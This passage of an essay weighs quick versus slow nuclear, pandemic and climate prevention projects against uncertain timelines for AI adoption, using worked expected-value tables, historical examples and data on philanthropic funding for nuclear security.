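With a five-year delay, only the first three projects help before AI takes over. With a 15-year delay, all of them do, and a treaty could be a better choice than a hotline if it removes much more risk each year. With a 40-year delay, the quick projects' head start matters little.

A project with a zero in the table can still be worth doing, because some benefits continue after institutions adopt AI. Carbon dioxide that a coal station never emits will never warm the planet. Data centres and robot factories would need a new transmission line as much as other users do. Warheads removed under a treaty would not return just because armies adopted AI. The vaccine platform could lose more of its value, since AI might design a better one, but regulators could still learn from the old platform's safety data.

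A short delay may also change how people pursue a goal without changing the goal. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and from land bases abroad, apart from some bombs for aircraft. The United States completed the withdrawal by July 1992 without a treaty. Someone who expects AI to transform nuclear command within ten years has a reason to favour steps like this over formal negotiations. On pandemics, the same person might prefer portable air filters and stockpiles of respirators to a vaccine that needs another eight years of work.

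### How sure would someone have to be?

Nobody knows which delay is right, so the choice depends on the probability of each one. Suppose a quick project provides one unit of benefit a year from year 1, while a slow one provides three units a year from year 9:

| Integration delay | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 | 0 |
| 15 years | 14 | 18 |
| 40 years | 39 | 93 |

The two projects provide equal benefits at a delay of 13 years. If all three delays are equally likely, the quick project's average benefit is 19 units and the slow project's is 37. The quick project is the better choice only if the probability of the five-year delay is above about 88%, with the rest split equally between the other two. The slow project does so well because its benefits are very large if the delay is long.

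Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which is about work on AI, recommends considering how much a strategy would achieve if a given case came true, as well as how probable that case is. A world that adopts AI within five years might be unusually dangerous. If each year of protection in that world were worth five times as much, the quick project would be the better choice once the probability of a five-year delay exceeded about 59%.

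Ord makes a similar calculation for a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. Ord sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. A commenter on the essay puts the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50%. If that automation transformed the world at once, the book would keep half its expected value. For work on nuclear or pandemic risk, both estimates probably overstate the loss, because institutions would take time to rely on the new AI.

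The same commenter argues that most people should focus on short timelines anyway. Plans for the near future are easier to make and usually still help if AI takes longer than expected, whereas slow plans are less useful if AI arrives early. Hotlines and sewage monitoring fit this argument well, since they would keep working for decades.

### Nearer protections and lasting ones

In the discussion of *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, a commenter called Denkenberger proposed moving money from slow work to faster protections. The slow work included building new research fields, making major cuts to nuclear arsenals, and getting better air filters and germicidal ultraviolet light widely adopted. Denkenberger would put more effort into early warning of pandemics, rapid scaling up of protections after an outbreak, and preventing or surviving a nuclear war. Denkenberger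 would also give adaptation to climate change more weight relative to emissions cuts.

The proposal makes sense for anyone who expects both transformative AI and its adoption within about ten years. It is less convincing if the delay is long, because emissions cuts keep helping for centuries, and somebody has to train the people who will run the early-warning systems. Ord points out that AI governance was a new field about ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord's rough guess is that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

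Slow work can also matter after a technological transition, even if it does not shape the transition. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, in the middle of the Industrial Revolution, and the ban lasted as steam power changed the economy. The campaigners did not need to predict factories or railways. Similarly, a strong taboo against using nuclear weapons could restrain governments whose armies rely on AI.

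Plenty of old rules did not last. In 1814 Parliament repealed apprenticeship rules from 1563, although many craftsmen wanted to keep them. The rules specified how people learned particular trades, and new production methods made them easier to attack. A treaty that bans an outcome, such as placing nuclear weapons in orbit, may therefore last longer than one that lists approved software.

Unfinished research can keep its value too. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI may be able to take up work that would have taken people decades to make practical, and that it will do this better if people have already made partial progress. The paper is about research on AI, but its argument also applies to work on how inspectors could confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design.

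### Undercut or outweighed?

The most serious objection to all this is that it addresses only whether AI makes a prevention project less useful. Many people who favour work on AI have a different argument in mind, which is that their work does more good with the same money. A hotline could keep all its value and still be a poor choice compared with a project that makes AI safer.

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* imply that AI is 100 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause an existential catastrophe. If so, to do as much good for the same money as an AI project, a nuclear project would have to remove 100 times as large a share of nuclear risk as the AI project removes of AI risk.

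The comparison changes for someone who cares most about large disasters that humanity would survive, because superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Money spent on a large risk may also fail to reduce it. Some work meant to make AI safer may have made it more capable sooner, and an expert on missile warning may achieve little by moving to AI research.

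On a more moderate version of the undercutting argument, AI removes perhaps 50 to 90% of the value of other work. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck rejects any general discount, because AI might also make a problem worse or raise the stakes of decisions made now, which would increase the value of current projects.

AI could make screening orders for synthetic DNA more valuable or less. As long as few people know how to make a dangerous virus, controlling the materials adds only some protection. If AI supplies the knowledge, the materials become the main barrier. In the 2025 forecasting study, experts' median estimate of the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic was five times higher if AI could match a top team of virologists. Suppose AI eventually takes over 70% of the value of screening but first multiplies the risk by five. Screening is then worth 5 × 0.3, or 1.5 times as much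 as before. If the risk stays the same, screening is worth only 30% as much. Forecasts made after the laboratory trial were lower, so the real multiplier could be well below five.

### Who pays for prevention?

The next dollar usually does more good in a field with few funders, and nuclear work has lost many of its funders. Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, report that 75 foundations made grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and only 25 in 1994. The largest funder, the MacArthur Foundation, announced in 2021 that it would leave.

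*What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, lists $83.7 million in grants for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021. Funding probably did fall, but the size of the drop is doubtful. Other counts for 2018 range from about $52 million to $81 million, and the most recent year in such a database often looks low because foundations report their grants late.

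Some money has returned to nuclear security. Carnegie Corporation of New York, which describes itself as the field's largest remaining private funder, leads a group of donors that began with $10.2 million for two years. Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that nearly 500 applicants competed for 12 grants worth a total of $5.44 million. According to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the group had received more than $68 million in promising proposals, so the grants covered about 8% of that amount. They support both quick and slow work, including $440,000 for crisis channels and possible routes to arms control, and $600,000 to study how inspectors might verify the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

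Though private money for reducing nuclear risk is scarce, more of it wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk much. The United States alone spends over $2 billion a year to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and materials, many times what foundations give. But governments seldom pay outsiders to criticise their nuclear plans, or to keep talking to a rival country after official talks have stopped.

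Figures for pandemic prevention are less complete. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's figures for research funding leave out clean indoor air and respirator stockpiles, two of the protections that could help soonest.
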